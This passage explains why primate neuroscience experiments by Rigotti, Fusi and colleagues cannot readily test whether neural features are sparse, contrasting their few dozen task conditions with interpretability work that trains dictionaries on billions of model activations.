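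The experiment can't measure how sparse the features are. The measured dimension of the neural responses can never exceed the number of conditions, however many neurons the researchers record. The maximum is lower still if some conditions produce similar responses. Fusi and colleagues give the example of a monkey reaching towards 27 targets. If the neural responses to each group of three neighbouring directions are nearly the same, the maximum dimension is about 9.

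The experiment's design also makes it hard to test for sparsity. By the delay period, every trial has a first object, a second object and a task, so none of these variables is ever absent. A test for sparsity would need thousands of varied inputs, with each feature missing from nearly all of them.

Rigotti and colleagues checked whether the neurons were sparse, since cells that each responded to one condition could also have produced the 24 dimensions. The activity was fairly dense, and the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality. This doesn't settle whether the features are sparse, because in Newgas's artificial network every neuron took part in computing every sparse AND.

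Fusi and colleagues recommend making tasks as complex as possible, but each condition has to recur often enough to average out the noise. This limits the experiments to a few dozen conditions, whereas interpretability researchers can train a dictionary on billions of activation vectors.
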